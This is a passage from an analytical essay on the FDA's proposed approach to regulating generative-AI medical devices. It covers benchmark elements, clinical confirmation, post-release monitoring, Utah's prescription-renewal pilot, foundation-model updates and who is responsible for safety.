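The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make it less directive. It would also look at realistic conversations as a whole. A user might first ask what methotrexate is for and, five messages later, ask whether to take a dose tonight. The FDA may rate a function as riskier if its users can't check the output, which is often true of patients and sometimes of general practitioners reading a specialist result.

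*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is only partly right, because independence affects the chance that someone will catch a wrong output but not how often the software produces one. Two chatbots could have the same position on both axes while one fails in 1 of 100 conversations and the other in 1 of 100,000.

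Covington notes that the FDA hasn't linked positions on the axes to particular amounts of evidence or to device Classes I, II and III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that if a small difference in category brings a much heavier burden, makers will design their products to avoid the stricter category. For instance, a maker might replace "go to the emergency department" with "many people with this symptom go to the emergency department". Judging by substance should prevent this, but reviewers would need examples to do it consistently.

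### Ten elements of a benchmark

The first stage of testing would be benchmarking, in which the maker runs large numbers of test cases without involving patients. The maker would test the finished device, including its prompt, retrieved documents and filters. Innolitics lists the ten elements that the FDA suggests, from which each maker would use those that suit its device. The questions about the tablet agent are invented:

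| Group | Element | A question for the tablet agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | How soon does it send someone who has taken methotrexate daily to get help? |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Does it advise on stopping antidepressants if a user keeps pleading? |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | Does it admit doubt when the leaflet is out of date? |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Does its advice take pregnancy and other medicines into account? |
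| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Does it ask about vomiting before it advises another tablet? |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Does it notice that someone has typed 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg? |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Can someone who reads poorly follow the reply? |
| Generalizability | Consistency | Does its advice stay the same when the user rewords the question? |
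| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Does it work as well for people who write in dialect? |
| Agents only | Planning and using tools | Does it notice that the prescription lookup failed? |

A device could fail by being too cautious, because the FDA would count needless refusals and needless hospital trips as errors, along with missed emergencies. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 users need emergency care. A chatbot that sends everyone to the hospital misses no emergencies but sends 990 people needlessly. Another chatbot recognizes 9 of the 10 emergencies and wrongly sends 5 percent of the other users, so it misses one emergency and causes about 50 needless trips. Someone has to decide how many needless trips are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency, since the benchmark can't determine that number.

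The maker would choose the methods and passing scores in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the foundation model's developer. The FDA appears open to a language model as a grader if it meets the same expectations. Innolitics, which builds such tests for device makers, welcomes this because clinicians could grade 1,000 replies and a model trained on their grades could grade the rest.

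Suppose that 10 of 10,000 replies are dangerous, and the grading model catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Clinicians could read the 108 or so flagged replies in an afternoon. The two dangerous replies the model missed are among the nearly 9,900 it passed, and a modest sample of those probably won't include either one. The grader saves a lot of work, but its misses limit what the benchmark can show.

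The questions in public benchmarks may also have been in the foundation model's training data, may have become too easy to separate good models from better ones, or may not resemble what patients ask. The law firm WSGR reports that the FDA is asking whether independent organizations could keep secret test sets and run some of the tests.

Lenz mainly criticizes the passing scores. Makers normally derive them from a product's written requirements, and the FDA doesn't explain how to write requirements for software whose output varies. The tablet agent's company had this difficulty with "gives safe advice" under IEC 62304. A standard list of ten elements would give it a better starting point but not a complete specification. Lenz also thinks benchmarking and the second stage, clinical confirmation, are essentially verification and validation under new names.

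### Five forms of clinical confirmation

A device with good benchmark scores may still work badly with real patients and busy staff. The FDA therefore suggests five ways to confirm its performance, in rising order of rigor and of patients' exposure to the device. The limits in the last column are specific to chatbots:

| Form | What happens | Limit for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes messages or records from past patients | A past patient can't answer the chatbot's questions |
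| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but its output stays hidden from those giving or receiving it | The patient never sees a reply, so no conversation develops |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors talk to the device | Actors play only the cases that someone has written |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases | They may disagree, or overlook what the chatbot failed to ask |
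| Prospective study | Researchers enroll patients and follow them, sometimes in a randomized trial | It is expensive and usually too small to measure rare harm |

The first two forms suit software that reads scans, because seeing the result doesn't change the image. With a chatbot, they mostly test the opening reply. Makers of conversational devices would probably need at least the testing with actors, even for fairly low-risk products.

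The FDA wouldn't require a prospective study in every case. That would have made a great difference to a company like Woebot Health, whose prescription product never completed its main trial. But waiving the study would make less sense for a therapy chatbot, because only following patients can show whether their depression improves.

Another question is what to compare the device with, since many medical questions have several acceptable answers. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". It also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it, which may be no care at all.

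The choice of comparison can decide whether a device passes. In a hypothetical example, a panel gives acceptable advice 98 percent of the time, a typical clinician 92 percent and a patient searching alone 70 percent. A chatbot that scores 90 percent would pass only if compared with the patient searching alone. That comparison is fair if the chatbot's users have no clinician, but less fair if the chatbot leads people to stop seeing one. In the Mexican trial of Mindsurf, women with the app were more likely to see a therapist, but that may not hold elsewhere.

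An average score also treats all errors alike. If the typical clinician's 8 percent of unacceptable answers are mostly harmless and some of the chatbot's 10 percent are fatal, the two-point difference greatly understates how much worse the chatbot is. The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes test the clinician and the device as a team. The news site DHInsights notes that it's unclear how a comparison with the average clinician would fit with legal liability when the device causes harm.

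### Does a medical exam work for a machine?

According to Innolitics, the FDA cites three academic proposals: one by Patel and Blumenthal (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026), a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (*JAMA*, 2026), and one by Freyer and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). The FDA adapts the idea of examining devices as clinicians are examined to device law and, as Lenz describes it, draws on medical training, licensing, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. It reasons that a device with open-ended input can't be tested on every message, just as doctors aren't tested on every case they might meet.

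The case for a new approach predates these papers. *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare*, a 2024 opinion article in Harvard Business Review, argues that the FDA's usual process won't work for generative AI because that process requires makers to show safety and effectiveness for very specific purposes.

A doctor's exam can be fairly short because the examiners already know that the candidate has spent years in classrooms and on wards. If she answers a written question about methotrexate correctly, they can assume she would also understand a patient who asked the same thing in slang.

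Examiners can't assume this about a language model, which may pass the written question and fail the reworded one. Prof. Valmed sometimes got different grades even when the question was worded the same way. The FDA's consistency element includes paraphrases, repeated runs, reordered information, and long conversations, so a device's exam would have to be much larger than a doctor's.

A maker can test software on far more cases than a medical school can give its students. It can simulate a rare emergency 5,000 times in one night, for example. Every copy of a given version is also the same, so evidence about one copy applies to any other with the same settings and data.

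The sameness also makes some errors worse. If 1 in 100 doctors misunderstands a new guideline, about 1 percent of patients may get wrong advice, and a colleague or pharmacist may notice that it differs from what other doctors say. If a single chatbot advises all those patients and gets the guideline wrong, they may all get the same bad advice. A pass mark high enough for a doctor may therefore be too low for a chatbot with a million users.

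Licensing also assumes that the person who passed the exam is the person who treats the patient. Doctors learn and forget, but usually gradually. When a supplier replaces a chatbot's foundation model, the updated chatbot is closer to a new candidate using the old one's license.

The Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The two approaches may differ little in practice, since the FDA would choose the elements of each test to suit the device's intended use. But the Chamber is right about the word, because a patient who hears that a chatbot has passed a medical competency test may ask it about anything.

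The comparison with doctors also raises a legal question, because US states license doctors while the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts worry about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and about confusion among regulators.

### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It suggests three kinds of monitoring. The first is re-benchmarking, which means repeating the original tests on a schedule and after events such as a model update. The second is review by independent clinicians, who would judge samples of real conversations against set criteria. The third is drift detection, which means checking whether performance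 declines as the users, the data or parts of the device change. For example, if the share of the tablet agent's users who write in Spanish rose from 5 to 20 percent, its average performance could fall without any change to the product.

Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of people and can bankrupt a company before it has anything to sell, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The article's author proposed the same exchange to the FDA's advisory committee in 2024. Innolitics is right that monitoring can provide information that a study before release misses, but the failures it finds have already reached patients, whereas failures in a simulation harm nobody.

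A short calculation shows how many. Suppose the tablet agent has 2,000 conversations a day, and clinicians read 100 of them, chosen at random. Each dangerous reply then has a 1 in 20 chance of being in the sample. The average number of dangerous replies up to and including the first one that a reviewer reads is:

1 / 0.05 = 20

This formula doesn't include the failure rate, so reviewers will on average first find dangerous advice at about the 20th instance, whether the agent gives it every day or once a month. A lower failure rate only lengthens the time before they find it.

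Twenty cases of bad advice about a vitamin may be acceptable. But if advice to take methotrexate daily seriously harms 1 in 10 patients who get it, as assumed earlier, 20 such replies would seriously harm two people on average before a reviewer saw any of this advice.

The company could do better by choosing which conversations to read. If 50 conversations a day concern weekly medicines, the clinicians could read all 50 and find the first dangerous reply within a day or so. This works only for dangers the company has thought of, so it should also keep reading some random conversations. The FDA also asks whether supervisory software could do part of the monitoring. Such software could read all 2,000 conversations, but it would have the same weakness as a language model that grades benchmarks, and someone would have to test it.

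The exchange therefore makes most sense for devices whose mistakes are mild, easy to notice and correctable, and least for those where a single mistake can kill, however good the monitoring. The two axes could help the FDA distinguish between these devices.

Lenz points out that older FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. Makers may also prefer the earlier release to the monitoring that comes with it. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' association, opposed universal monitoring requirements in comments on an earlier FDA request and asked for an approach based on risk and existing quality rules.

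### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's 2026 pilot resembles supervised practice: Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions, and doctors review early cases. Renewal is a sensible place to start because a doctor has already chosen the medicine and the patient has taken it. On the FDA's axes, a system that renews prescriptions by itself counts as acting alone, but the possible harm depends on the drug and on what has changed since the last prescription.

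The American Medical Association (AMA) is wary of the pilot. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* quotes an article about it in *The Salt Lake Tribune* by the association's chief executive, John Whyte. Whyte argues that patients need to trust that such systems are safe, effective and under meaningful oversight, and that doctors need to trust that someone has rigorously evaluated them before they become part of care. The AMA has an interest here, since it represents the people who now renew prescriptions. But his point that evaluation should come first is a fair objection to any scheme that learns mainly from its first patients.

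The number of early cases limits what a review of them can show. Suppose doctors check the first 300 renewals for one group of medicines and find no mistakes. By the rule of three, the system could still be wrong in 1 percent of cases. Unusual patients are a bigger problem. If 1 in 200 patients has become pregnant since the last prescription, there is a 22 percent chance that none of the 300 has (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). The review would then not show whether the system asks about pregnancy.

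A supervisor can ask a junior doctor what she would do if the patient were pregnant. The equivalent for software is to test it on simulated pregnant patients before its first real renewal. So early review works best alongside benchmarking, and the count of reviewed cases should restart whenever the model changes substantially.

### Updates by the foundation model's supplier

The FDA asks how a device maker should detect and assess changes that a developer makes to the underlying foundation model. The possible controls range from a note in the device maker's quality records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The original benchmark results would serve as the baseline. The FDA can authorize a change in advance only if the model's developer gives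 notice and keeps the old version running in the meantime.

A maker that isn't told about a change has to detect it itself. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a test every night would be enough. Whether it is depends on the size of the change. If the tablet agent's failure rate on some requirement rose from 1 to 10 percent, a nightly test of 300 conversations would show about 30 failures instead of 3, and the company could detect the change by the next morning.

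A rise from 1 to 2 percent is much harder to detect. It would take roughly 2,300 test conversations, or eight nights at 300 a night. By then, with 2,000 real conversations a day, the new version would have caused about 160 extra failures. A contract that guarantees fixed versions and advance notice would protect patients better than testing alone.

The FDA is considering a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to learn more about the models. A supplier would send the agency confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the supplier's permission, so the FDA could use one file for many devices. Hall Render lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different groups of patients, and commitments about updates.

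The file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) also reports. The maker might never see the file, so an FDA reviewer could know about a weakness that is missing from the maker's risk analysis because nobody told the maker about it. The EU's AI Act instead requires suppliers to give documentation directly to the companies that build on their models.

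It's also unclear why a supplier would take part, and the FDA itself refers to the "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks a file could become a selling point, which is plausible for suppliers that want medical customers. The commitment to announce updates may be the most valuable part, because a description of the old model helps little once a new one is running.

### Questions about agents

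The FDA asks whether agentic systems need further tests because they act over many steps, use outside tools and give people fewer chances to intervene, but it doesn't propose separate rules for them. Some of their work, such as arranging care or writing notes, may not count as a device function. Controlling another medical device or taking a clinically significant action would be more likely to count.

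A single product could fall on both sides of the boundary. The tablet agent is doing office work when it moves a reminder because the user has a late meeting, but it is arguably changing her treatment when it moves the reminder because she took her last tablet late. It uses the same tool in the same way both times, so a test of the tool alone couldn't distinguish the two cases.

The benchmark element for agents covers whether they plan safely, recognize errors in tools and stop for human approval before irreversible actions. Requiring approval for irreversible actions is sensible, but reversible actions can also add up to harm, as when a patient keeps delaying her reminder by an hour. Tests for agents therefore need to simulate days or weeks of use and run each task repeatedly.

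### Who should be responsible

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

Some of the disagreement predates the paper. After the advisory committee's first meeting in 2024, AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had the powers it needed, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). In its comments, the Chamber is closer to AdvaMed's view. It wants the two axes to inform how makers manage risk and gather evidence, but not to become a new classification system.

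The Chamber also argues that the FDA shouldn't presume that a function is riskier just because patients use it. Its example is a tool that helps someone prepare for an appointment, which is safer than one that tells her to change her medicine today. The first axis already accounts for that difference, and the example doesn't address the FDA's concern that a patient is less likely than a doctor to notice a wrong answer.

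Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This fits the FDA's existing position that the maker is responsible for the finished device, and it is reasonable for anything a doctor can't see or test.

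It works less well for things the maker can't see. If a hospital replaces the leaflets that the tablet agent retrieves and the new ones contain a mistake, the maker may have no way to know. The FDA is asking how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians and hospitals. A useful first rule would require anyone changing a part of the device to tell the maker beforehand.
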